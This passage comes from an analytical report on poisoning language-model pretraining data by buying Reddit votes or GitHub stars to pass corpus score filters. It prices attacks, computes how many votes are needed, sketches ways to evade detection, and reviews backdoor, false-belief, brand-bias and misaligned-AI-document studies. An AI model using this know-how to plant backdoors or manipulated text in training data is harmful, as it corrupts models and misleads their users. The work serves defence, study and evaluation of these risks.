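Some code filters count stars on GitHub rather than votes on Reddit, and researchers know more about that market. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched public records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns:

- **Low activity:** an account starred one repository, did at most one other thing there on the same day, and then did nothing more on GitHub. The team counted such stars only in repositories with at least 50 suspect ones.
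- **Lockstep:** a group of at least 50 accounts starred the same set of at least ten repositories, and each repository got stars from 25 or more of them within 30 days.

Real users sometimes fit the low-activity pattern, for example if they open an account, star a friend's project and lose interest. The lockstep pattern rarely arises by chance, but is expected if a seller uses the same accounts for many customers and promises quick delivery. Lockstep groups supplied 4.93 million of the suspected stars and low-activity accounts 1.06 million.

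A repository can attract fake stars without its owner buying any, so the team also looked for sudden bursts. It counted a repository as having a campaign if suspected stars numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of all its stars in a single month, and also made up more than 10% of its total. This left 18,617 repositories and 3.81 million stars, or about 1.2% of all recorded stars. The six million in the title is the total before this step.

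To check the method, He and colleagues ran it on a known malware operation and found 81% of its 847 repositories and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories with campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample, and 57% of the accounts had disappeared, compared with 4%. These results are good evidence that the method finds something abnormal, but proving that any particular star was fake would take information that only GitHub has, such as the accounts' IP addresses.

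The names of the deleted repositories suggest that most offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, which He and colleagues think were probably disguises for malware. Of the surviving repositories they examined, 23% were spam or phishing, 17% were related to AI and 13% to blockchain. Many of the AI repositories belonged to academic papers or startups.

One malicious repository was presented as a blockchain application but contained code that stole cryptocurrency. It had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake, so it would have met the Pile's requirement of more than 100 stars. Another, with 197 suspected fake stars, looked like a machine learning project until someone added a malware link six months after its creation. More than a year later, 175 of those stars (89%) were still there, whereas GitHub had removed almost all the fake stars from a third malicious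 repository.

In July 2024, sellers advertised GitHub stars at $0.10 to $2.00 each. A new repository has no stars, so an attacker would have to buy all 101 needed to meet the Pile's requirement. That would cost between $10.10 and $202 if GitHub removed none of them. This is hundreds of times the price of two Reddit votes, mainly because the attacker has to buy many more stars than votes.

Five stars, the minimum that the SantaCoder and OpenCoder teams tested, would cost between 50 cents and $10. Minimum orders of 20 to 100 stars can raise that price. The cheapest order that He and colleagues list is 20 stars at 12 cents each, or $2.40. If sellers of Reddit votes also have minimum orders, someone promoting a single page will pay more than 4 cents, but may be able to spread a large order over many pages.

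Fake stars seem to be a poor way to attract real users, though that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to pass a star threshold. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in its real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with 1% more real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending page that covers five programming languages.

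Campaigns peaked in July 2024, when 3,499 repositories had them, or about one in six of those that received at least 50 stars that month. A corpus builder who collected code much later would have missed most of these repositories, since 84% of the repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days. This also makes it harder for an attacker to get his code into a corpus, because he has to keep the repository online until someone copies it.

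The study can't show how often people buy just enough stars to pass a low threshold. Because many sellers require an order of at least 50 stars, He and colleagues ignored smaller purchases. Their count of campaigns would therefore not include a repository that bought 20 stars to pass a 5-star filter.

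## How well manipulation works and how much is caught

An attacker's costs depend on how real users react and on the survival share, the fraction of the attacker's votes that still count at the snapshot. An early upvote makes a post more visible, and real users may then add their own votes. Researchers have tested this reaction in an experiment on Reddit, which also provides some evidence about the survival share.

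### Random votes on real posts

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports an experiment that ran on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post and assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability. The program cast any vote after a random delay of up to an hour, and recorded the post's score four days later.

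The sample contained 93,019 posts: 30,998 with an extra upvote, 30,796 with an extra downvote and 31,225 with neither. The researchers assigned posts to the three groups at random, so the groups should otherwise have been alike. They subtracted their own votes from the scores before comparing the groups, so the remaining differences show how other users reacted.

An upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5.15%. Upvoted posts were also 7.9% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. These increases are relative, so if 10 posts in 10,000 would have reached 2,000 anyway, upvoting all 10,000 would raise that number to 12 or 13. The researchers give no margin of error for the 24.6%, and because so few posts reach 2,000, the true figure could be quite different.

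Averages describe these data poorly because a few posts have very high scores. Suppose 99 posts have a score of 2 and one has a score of 5,000. If the popular post gains another 572 points, the average for all 100 rises by 11%, even though the other 99 scores haven't changed. Glenski and Weninger therefore repeated the comparison without the top 1% of posts, and also used two tests that compare whole distributions instead of averages. The differences remained in both cases.

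They attribute most of the gain to visibility, which fits the way Reddit's ranking gives the most weight to the first few votes. Timing mattered less than they expected, since an upvote cast after an hour had nearly as much effect as an immediate one. The effect varied between communities. An upvote made a statistically significant difference in 22% of the top 500 subreddits, and the number of posts a subreddit received did not predict which ones.

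A parallel experiment on comments gave different results. A downvote lowered a comment's final score by 37.4% on average, while an upvote did not significantly raise the average score. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so in a long thread one downvote may be enough to hide a comment.

The comment results are less reliable, though. The program should have split the comments about evenly, but 35,704 got an upvote and 28,952 got no vote, a gap far too large to be due to chance. If comments dropped out of one group more often than another, the groups may have differed from the start. The paper also gives two different totals for the sample, 96,486 and 128,316.

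### One vote near a threshold of 3

For a filter with a low threshold, the median score matters more than the average score or the chance of reaching the front page. In their earlier paper on the same posts, Glenski and colleagues found that the extra upvote left the median score at 2, while the extra downvote lowered it to 1.

Those medians exclude the researchers' own votes, which a corpus builder's filter would count. Including those votes raises the median score of upvoted posts to 3, which is WebText's threshold, and lowers the median for downvoted posts to 0. At least half of the upvoted posts therefore reached the threshold, compared with at most half of the posts left alone.

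An attacker with an ordinary post in 2013 would often have needed to supply only one of the two votes, because a real user supplied the other. He can't rely on this, because readers may find his page less appealing than a typical post, and a quiet subreddit may have nobody to vote. With comments, he would usually need to supply both votes, since most comments in the experiment got none from other users.

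The reaction of other users adds little at this level. According to one of the tests, the share of posts reaching any given score differed by at most about 8 percentage points between upvoted and untouched posts, so the extra visibility raised the share reaching 3 by no more than that. An attacker facing a threshold of 100 has more to gain from visibility, because real users might provide most of the votes. How much more is unclear, because the program never gave a post more than one vote.

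Glenski and Weninger use the term "vote nudging" for asking a few friends to upvote a new post and then leaving it to grow by itself. They consider it the easiest and most common form of manipulation, but say it is hard to know how often it happens. The friends' votes alone can be enough to meet a threshold of 3.

### Did Reddit count the votes?

Glenski and Weninger write that they are "certain that all of our votes were counted." They periodically checked that Reddit had not blocked their accounts or ignored their votes, and they avoided the usual signs of vote spam by not favoring any subreddit, subject or author. Reddit was not involved in the experiment, so it presumably had not exempted the accounts from its checks.

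The results suggest that Reddit counted most of the program's upvotes. The researchers subtracted one point from the score of every upvoted post. If Reddit had ignored most of the upvotes, the median for these posts would then have been one point below the control group's, but both medians were 2. The program cast about 129,000 votes on posts and comments in five months.

This is the best available evidence that automated votes on Reddit can survive, and it suggests a survival share close to 1. But the votes were unusually inconspicuous because the program chose posts at random, gave each a single vote, and cast about as many downvotes as upvotes. An attacker has to give the same page at least two votes, and all of the attacker's votes favor pages they care about. Reddit has also had more than 12 years to improve its detection.

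Small orders are harder to detect than large ones. He and colleagues found fake GitHub accounts that starred the same repositories in groups of at least 50, which made them detectable. A threshold of 3 doesn't require votes to arrive in groups. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 accounts, so a different pair could upvote each of 1,000 pages, with each account casting only 20 votes. Reddit might still notice that all 1,000 links led to the same website, or that the accounts shared an internet connection. Glenski and Weninger describe several votes from one internet address as easy for a platform to catch.

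### Brigading

In brigading, real members of one group vote together on content elsewhere. They may act because a post offends them or because someone they follow asked them to. The attacker doesn't have to pay them, but he needs a group that cares about the page, and he can't control exactly how many votes it casts. Brigading therefore works well for promoting or burying a few controversial pages but poorly for getting 1,000 dull ones into a corpus.

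These votes are harder for a platform to discount than bought ones. A seller's accounts may be new, share connections or serve many customers, whereas members of a brigade use their own long-standing accounts on their own devices. A platform can detect a brigade because many people arrive from the same place at about the same time, but a link shared innocently produces the same pattern, so cancelling all such votes will cancel many sincere ones. It is also unclear which of these votes count as manipulation, since someone who follows a link from another subreddit, reads the article and likes it has given an honest opinion.

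Glenski and Weninger are more optimistic and write that platforms can easily detect and stop most brigading. They base this on research into spam campaigns elsewhere, not on a measurement of Reddit. They also describe a preventive measure, the "no-participation" link, which let people from another subreddit read a discussion but not vote in it. For example, a no-participation link from a New York Yankees community to a Boston Red Sox one would keep Yankees fans from voting down their rivals' posts. This works only if people use the link, and it doesn't stop groups that organize outside Reddit.

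Cases on review sites show how large and fast such campaigns can be. *The Promise*, a 2016 film about the Armenian genocide, had more than 80,000 ratings on IMDb after three screenings, so most of the people who rated it can't have seen it. Many of the ratings were either 1 or 10 out of 10. In 2020 a YouTuber asked his subscribers to give the animated series *Interspecies Reviewers* the top rating on MyAnimeList, and within 24 hours it had the second-highest score there. Reddit's voting works differently, but an archive that records scores within a day could capture a similar surge before anyone had time to correct it.

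A brigade can also keep pages out. If a post has a score of s and the threshold is T, its opponents need

s − T + 1

net downvotes to push it below the line. Under WebText's rule, a post with a score of 10 drops out after eight. If a page has several submissions and the builder uses the highest score, the opponents have to push every qualifying one below the threshold. Under the aggregate rule they can concentrate on the submission that is easiest to reach.

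The random-vote experiment suggests that downvotes work best against pages with little support. A single downvote led other users to lower the typical post's score by a further point, but it did not reduce a post's chance of becoming very popular. A small campaign could therefore remove obscure pages on a subject while leaving the best-known ones in place. A dataset builder would have trouble noticing, because the missing pages would look like the many others that nobody voted for.

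Comments seem more exposed. In the experiment, a single downvote cut a comment's chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by 46.6%. Such downvotes would keep some comments out of Dolma, which requires a comment score of 3, though the doubts about the comment groups apply here too.

### Planted posts in 2026

The manipulation that moderators have reported in 2026 is instead meant to influence chatbots' answers. In late May, the moderators of r/Biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and other ways to improve the body, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that they blamed companies selling these products, which had been planting posts for chatbots to find. The moderators called this "AEO", or answer engine optimization, which means writing material so that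 chatbots will use it in their answers.

Jacobs's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* describes the method in more detail. A company has someone ask a broad question that people like to argue about, such as whether the hype around vitamin D is justified. The thread attracts real replies, and the company's accounts then mention the brand in passing. Ordinary users write most of the discussion, so deleting the thread would also remove their comments.

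The moderators said the accounts were often "warmed up", with posting histories that made them look like typical users. Companies also paid real people to take part. An account's age and karma are weak evidence against either tactic, because a seller can build up both before using the account. One moderator said that finding these posts now relied on pattern recognition, which carried a real risk of punishing innocent people.

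This testimony is useful for understanding methods, but it can't show how common they are. Moderators know only about the campaigns they spot, and they can be wrong about those. Jacobs's article contains no count of planted posts and no independent check of the accounts.

Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes stealth marketing by brands that want ChatGPT or Gemini to mention them. Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities* gives the example of ReachLLM, a startup that writes Reddit posts and other content for this purpose. Its founder told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the posts within a day, but admitted that Reddit had removed some of the same posts as spam.

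A chatbot that cites a new post has usually found it by searching after someone asked a question. The program gives the post's text to the model along with the question, without changing the model itself. Once the post is gone, the chatbot can no longer retrieve it from Reddit, but a marketer who wanted citations that week may already have gotten them. Pretraining, which does change the model, happens long before the question. A post can enter a pretraining corpus only if it is available when a builder or an archive collects it.

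The practices in Jacobs's article all concern what chatbots retrieve and cite, although its subheading describes the spam as meant to "train AI". None of these reports shows a company trying to pass a vote threshold in a pretraining corpus. Marketers have little reason to try, because retrieval gives quicker results that they can check. In another article, Koebler quotes researchers who found that 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit could make AI agents produce spam "pretty consistently."

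The same posts could end up in training data by accident. OpenAI and Google license content from Reddit, and a thread that attracts enough real votes will pass a score filter whatever its author intended. The 2026 cases therefore show only that people have the accounts, skills and commercial motive to plant text on Reddit. Evidence that someone intends to influence pretraining would have to come from elsewhere, such as a seller's offer or a leaked plan.

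### What Reddit says it catches

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in June 2026 that the company revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026). Reddit said in July that its systems catch roughly 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. It also claimed to prevent 23 million views of spam a day, which must be an estimate because prevented views can't be counted.

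Reddit checks accounts when they are created and uses language models to look for coordinated behavior that its older systems missed. Under its March 2026 human-verification rule, it also tests any account its system flags as potentially automated, according to Social Media Today's *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views*.

The rule should make large numbers of bots more expensive to run. It does much less to stop people who are paid to vote, since they can pass the test. It also doesn't apply to accounts that never look automated, which may well include the warmed-up profiles in r/Biohackers.

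Reddit has also made some manipulation harder for outsiders to detect. In 2025 it began letting users hide their posting history, and PPC Land reports that moderators soon noticed bot farms using the feature. Reddit's own systems still have access to the hidden history, but a volunteer moderator may not be able to check whether an account praises the same brand everywhere it posts.

Moderators made more than 52% of all removals of posts and comments on Reddit between July and December 2025, according to Reddit figures cited by Kumari. But they also remove posts that are rude or off topic, so the percentage doesn't measure how well they catch manipulation, and it doesn't cover votes.

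Two million revoked votes a day sounds like a strong defense, but a count of removals doesn't reveal how many manipulated votes Reddit missed. If people cast V manipulated votes and Reddit correctly revokes R of them, the average survival share is

σ = 1 − R / V

Reddit has published R, at least roughly. It can't publish V, because that would require it to know about the votes it failed to detect. The same announcement fits very different situations:

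| Manipulated votes cast per day | Votes revoked per day | Survival share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 million | 2 million | 5% |
| 4 million | 2 million | 50% |
| 20 million | 2 million | 90% |

A higher count next year would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean better detection or more manipulation. Some of the revoked votes may also have come from real users, which would make R too large and the survival share look too low.

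An attacker could not learn much about his own chances from the average anyway. Crude bots that cast thousands of votes may account for most of the 2 million votes that Reddit revokes in a day, while two votes from well-kept accounts go unnoticed. Filling 1% of a corpus the size of WebText would take 160,000 votes, or 8% of that daily number. Spread over a year, those votes would hardly affect the totals.

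Reddit also reports a 20% fall in users' exposure to spam in the first quarter of 2026, which comes closer to measuring success. Engadget says the fall is from the previous quarter, whereas Kumari and Social Media Today say it is from the year before. Either way, exposure depends on how many people see a post, and an attacker who wants only a score of 3 would prefer that nobody saw the post.

How quickly Reddit revokes votes also matters, because an archive may record the score first. Engadget reports that Reddit now acts within five seconds of detecting a violation, but that figure excludes the time taken to detect it and appears in a passage about hateful and violent content. It therefore doesn't show how quickly Reddit revokes bought votes.

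### Buying fake engagement to test platforms

Outside testers can get around the missing total by buying engagement themselves, because they then know how much they received and can later count how much remains. NATO StratCom COE does this every year. Its 2025 test, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), covered seven platforms, but not Reddit.

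The team opened 28 fake accounts, four on each platform, and published 126 posts on harmless subjects. It then bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten providers. It reported more than 100,000 fake engagements from 30,011 accounts. The main test produced 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. These add up to 99,045, so the reported total probably includes followers or a separate advertising test.

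The main test reportedly cost €252, but that figure is uncertain because the same amount is reported for the advertising test, whose two parts cost €130 and €121. Even if the main test cost several times as much, each like or comment would have cost very little.

The team counted the remaining engagement after four weeks and checked the accounts behind it after five.

| Platform | Engagement left in 2024 test | Engagement left in 2025 test | Fake accounts removed, 2025 |
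|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 79% | 56% | 55% |
| VKontakte | 99% | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | 93% | 79% | 39% |
| TikTok | 100% | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| Instagram | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| Bluesky | Not tested | 100% | 55% |

The report contains two figures for the share of bought engagement that remained on TikTok after four weeks, 83% in its text and 68% in its table. The average across the seven platforms was 74% or 72%, depending on which figure is right. Even so, every platform the team had previously tested removed more bought engagement than in 2024.

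Removing an account doesn't always remove what it did. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted 96% of the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts and none of their engagement. Reddit claims to remove 100,000 automated accounts a day, according to PPC Land. If the votes of those accounts stay in the score, removing the accounts doesn't undo their effect on a filter.

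The test also showed that a platform may be able to find fake engagement but not do so routinely. After the researchers gave TikTok a sample of their posts, the company removed the fake activity from those posts but left it on the others. Reporting fake accounts helped less. No platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts the team reported, and X removed only 2.5%.

Slow delivery may be another sign of resistance. Providers delivered about 76.5% of what the team ordered within 72 hours, compared with 96% in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat the delay as evidence that platforms are blocking more engagement, but sellers might also have adapted by spreading out their deliveries to look more natural.

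These results don't transfer directly to Reddit. The team bought engagement in bulk for posts by new accounts, which should be easier to notice than two votes on a link. But Reddit's ranking depends on votes, and the company sells its content as authentic opinion, so it may work harder to protect scores than other platforms do to protect likes. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

### How many bought votes survive?

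There is not enough evidence to give a range for Reddit's survival share in 2026. The random-vote experiment suggests a value near 1, but it tested only single, scattered votes in 2013. Harper and McGregor's bought votes lasted long enough to work in 2016, but it is unclear how many Reddit canceled. Reddit's own figures are compatible with almost any value.

For planning, one can use the NATO StratCom test's range of about 0.4 to 1 for the share of fake engagement that survives, as long as one labels it as coming from other platforms after four weeks. The range may be too low for a corpus based on an archive that records scores within a day, because platforms have had less time to remove fake votes. It may be too high for a corpus like RedCaps, whose builders waited at least six months to collect scores. Survival can vary widely even on one site, as on GitHub, where one malicious repository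 kept most of its fake stars and another lost almost all of them.

At a threshold of 3, the uncertainty matters less than it might seem. Suppose nobody else votes and each bought vote survives independently with probability σ. If an attacker buys k votes, the chance that at least two survive is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ − kσ(1 − σ)ᵏ⁻¹

The subtracted terms are the chances that none survives and that exactly one does. This gives the number of votes he needs for at least a 90% chance of reaching 3:

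| Survival share | Where the value comes from | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bluesky | 2 |
| 0.84 | Instagram | 3 |
| 0.56 | YouTube | 6 |
| 0.43 | X | 8 |
| 0.10 | Hypothetical | 38 |

If Reddit canceled nine out of ten bought votes, the attacker's cost for votes would rise by a factor of 19, to 76 cents a page (38 votes at the sellers' advertised price of 2 cents each).

The calculation makes the attack look easier than it is if Reddit's decisions about the attacker's votes are linked. A platform that discovers a seller may cancel all of that seller's votes at once, in which case buying 38 votes from that seller is no safer than buying two. Larger orders are also more conspicuous, so the share of votes that survive may fall as he buys more. He could respond by splitting the order between sellers or posting the link again from another account.

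A test like NATO StratCom's could settle much of this. Researchers would publish harmless links in quiet subreddits, buy two votes for some of them, leave the rest alone, and record the scores after an hour, a day and a month. With 400 bought votes, the estimated survival rate would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points if each vote survived or vanished independently. It would be less precise if votes from one seller tended to disappear together, so the researchers would need to buy from many sellers. Without Reddit's permission, the test would break its rules on vote manipulation.

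## From an accepted page to an effect on a model

Passing a vote threshold only puts a page's URL on a list. The builder still has to download the page, extract its text, remove duplicates and apply any other filters, and the developer then decides how often to use the text in training. Even then, the model may learn little from the page, or lose what it learned in later training.

### Having the text in place at the right time

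The planted text has to be online when the builder downloads the page. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers can sometimes time this precisely. The researchers studied Wikipedia, which offers dataset builders regular copies of the whole site, called dumps. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is live when Wikipedia copies the article stays in that dump for good.

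Wikipedia starts its dumps on a published schedule and copies the articles in a fixed order. The researchers could usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when it would copy a given article. About 32% of reversals of edits took more than an hour. The researchers estimate that an attacker could have gotten malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a dump. They made no edits to test this, and they expect that blocked accounts and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker below that figure.

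Someone who buys Reddit votes chooses when to post, so they need such predictions less. Keeping the page online is harder, because the dataset builder may not download it until years later.

Carlini and colleagues also studied image datasets that are lists of web addresses. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later users of the list would download. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million. A list of upvoted links has the same weakness, because the links keep their old votes after a domain is sold. People who use a released copy of the text, such as OpenWebText2, are not affected by changes made after its builders downloaded the pages.

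### What extraction and filtering remove

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much planted text gets through the next steps. They studied comments posted on other people's web pages rather than pages selected by votes. To avoid harming real sites, they took saved pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with short questions and answers, and processed the pages with the tools behind Dolma 3, a newer corpus in the Dolma series.

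| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All four steps | 4.0% |

An attacker who writes his own page in English should do better than 4%. His page should pass the language filters, which would raise the total to about 10% if the other rates stayed the same. His text would also be the main content of the page, which extraction tools are designed to keep.

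The filters didn't single out the planted comments. After extraction, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the remaining steps, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. Their results come from one set of filters, and another developer's filters could be stricter or looser.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In a separate test, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims, so claims in ordinary prose are harder to filter out than gibberish.

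### Why copies don't help

Duplicate removal leaves about one copy of a text, no matter how many web addresses an attacker publishes it at. For GPT-3, this step shrank the datasets by an average of 10%.

Comments can escape duplicate removal because the pages around them differ. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, a filter that compared whole documents did not change how many comments got through. A page that consists only of the planted text lacks this protection.

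Varied texts may also teach a model more. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained existing models on invented documents that treated a false claim as true. They found that models trained on a wide range of documents were more likely to apply the claim in new situations than models trained on paraphrases of one description.

### How often the model sees a page

Developers can train on some documents more often than others. For GPT-3, for example, OpenAI published the share of training that came from each dataset. One of these datasets was WebText2, an enlarged version of WebText whose pages were also chosen by votes. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), OpenAI added Reddit links from January to October 2018 and again required at least 3 karma.

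The table below uses figures from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. A pass means that the model goes through a whole dataset once.

| Dataset | Share of all available tokens | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText2 | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Filtered Common Crawl | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |

GPT-3 therefore trained on the average WebText2 page 6.6 times as often as on the average crawled page (2.9 / 0.44). Its training left out more than half of the crawled pages. Dividing each dataset's share of training by its size gives a ratio of 7.9, and rounding alone doesn't explain the difference. Either way, OpenAI's choice of weights made a page in WebText2 much more useful to an attacker than a page in the crawl.

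Developers of newer models may use very different sampling weights, and many don't publish them. An attacker who buys votes may therefore not know whether a developer will train on the page three times or not at all.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many planted documents it takes to change a model (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They tried to install a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The behavior they chose was producing gibberish.

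Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more training text for larger models, up to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random points and varied the amount of ordinary text for the two smaller models. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

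To test the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger. They compared the answers' perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The smallest model was trained on the same number of documents mixed into a much smaller amount of ordinary text, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the greater dilution.

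The researchers also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of planted documents mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor.

Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, so the documents didn't have to get past votes or filters. They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, the later stage that turns a model into a helpful assistant. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted in pretraining can partly survive that stage.

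The effect of 250 pages also depends on sampling weights, which determine how often pages from each dataset appear in training. If 250 pages had entered GPT-3's filtered crawl, the model would have trained on only about 110 of them. In WebText2, the same number of pages would have appeared about 725 times in total, though repeating one page three times may not have the same effect as using three different pages.

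### What 250 pages might cost

At a threshold of 3, the earlier cost formula gives a price per accepted page of 7 cents in the low-cost case and $11.36 in the high-cost case. The votes, accounts and pages needed for 250 accepted pages would therefore cost roughly $17.50 in the low-cost case and $2,840 in the high-cost case. If only some accepted pages reach the training data, the attacker needs more than 250 accepted pages.

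The table shows three possible rates at which accepted pages reach the training data. The rate in the first row is 100%. The second row uses the rate from WebText, where about 8 million documents came from 45 million links, and the third uses the result for planted comments.

| Share of accepted pages that reach training | Accepted pages needed | Low-cost case | High-cost case |
|---|---|---|---|
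| 100% | 250 | $18 | $2,840 |
| 18% | 1,400 | $98 | $16,000 |
| 4% | 6,300 | $440 | $72,000 |

These are illustrations rather than estimates of a real attack. WebText's losses include duplicates and Wikipedia pages, which a careful attacker would avoid. The high-cost case assumes paying a person to write every page, which would be unnecessary for gibberish. But later filters are most likely to reject gibberish, so losses could exceed 96%.

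The calculation may also not apply to attackers with other aims. Someone installing a backdoor can pick a trigger that appears almost nowhere else, so no other text competes with the planted documents. A claim about a well-known company or historical event competes with everything else in the corpus on that subject. Changing how a model describes itself is a still broader aim, because it affects the model's answers to many kinds of question.

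### How much text it takes to change a belief

Researchers say that a model "believes" a claim if it consistently answers and acts as though the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues, in their main experiments, trained Llama 3.3 70B on one false claim at a time, using 40,000 invented documents about the claim mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible ones to the obviously false idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

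The 40,000 invented documents are 160 times the 250 that were enough in the backdoor study. The model's answers often relied on the false claim in practical tasks and still supported it when another model generated arguments against it. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were harder to implant and easier to remove.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used 10,000 documents per false fact to make a set of models for comparison. They chose that number, and fewer might have been enough.

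In the cost cases above, 10,000 accepted pages would cost between $700 and $114,000 before any losses. That range is not an estimate of what it would cost to give a model a false belief. Both studies changed a finished model with a concentrated set of documents, whereas pages planted in a pretraining corpus would be spread among billions of others and followed by more training. But a model still in pretraining may not yet have learned the correct answer, which could make it easier to mislead.

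Dilution may matter more for beliefs than for backdoors. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested models after extra pretraining with different proportions of false text. The models gave the false answer more often as the proportion rose, and more than 55% of the time when it was 90% or 100%. Someone buying votes could not get close to those proportions in a large corpus. But when all the text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 100,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the tokens in the 250 backdoor documents.

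### Brand preferences

Graf and colleagues tested something closer to what a commercial attacker would want. They trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with short passages that favored one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They checked which brand the models assigned a higher probability in otherwise identical sentences. A model with no preference would assign the favored brand the higher probability about 50% of the time.

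These are the results for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, before and after training it to follow instructions:

| Planted share of tokens | Favored brand chosen, before | Favored brand chosen, after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The smallest dose had a clear effect at first, but instruction training removed about four-fifths of it. Smaller models kept more of the bias when the dose was high. When the planted passages had no question-and-answer labels, and so looked more like ordinary prose, the largest model kept no bias.

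For this model, 0.001% of the training text was about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 backdoor documents. But the passages were short, so it took roughly 10,000 of them to reach that total. The team drew them from only 40 different texts for each pair of brands, so each text appeared hundreds of times. Such repetition is plausible for comments on many websites, but if each copy were a separate page, duplicate removal would eliminate most of them.

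The test also measured only which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability, not whether a chatbot would recommend the brand to a customer. The models initially had almost no preference between the brands, and an established reputation would probably be harder to change.

### How models describe AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes the model behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included invented articles, stories and papers about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. One model got documents in which the systems deceived people or sought power, and another got documents in which they behaved well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations.

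The model chose the bad action 45% of the time without the extra documents, 51% with the negative ones, and 9% with the positive ones. The negative documents raised the rate only in situations they covered. On textbook questions, for which the team had generated no documents, the rate stayed at 40% with the negative documents and fell to 6% with the positive ones.

After post-training, the model with positive documents still behaved better than the ordinary one, but so did the model with negative documents. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in later training. Someone who planted stories about hostile AI to make a model behave worse could therefore end up improving its behavior.

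The team also generated far more text than a small campaign could get accepted. It produced about 7.4 million negative documents, nearly as many as WebText contained. At a threshold of 3, getting that many pages accepted would take about 15 million surviving votes, which would cost about $520,000 even in the low-cost case. The team didn't look for the smallest amount of text that works, so a narrower change might take much less.

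### Has anyone done this?

None of these studies documents anyone altering a model by manipulating votes. The researchers planted the text themselves, under controlled conditions. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, and Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They searched two image datasets for signs that someone had bought expired domains to replace the pictures hosted there. They found one suspicious domain in the first dataset, which belonged to a domain reseller and showed advertisements, and none in the second. Their search did not cover vote manipulation.

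The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A small trigger could go unnoticed because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. To trace a strange answer back to bought votes, an investigator would need the list of training pages and a record of who voted for them, and outsiders have neither for most commercial models.

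## Making a vote filter harder to buy

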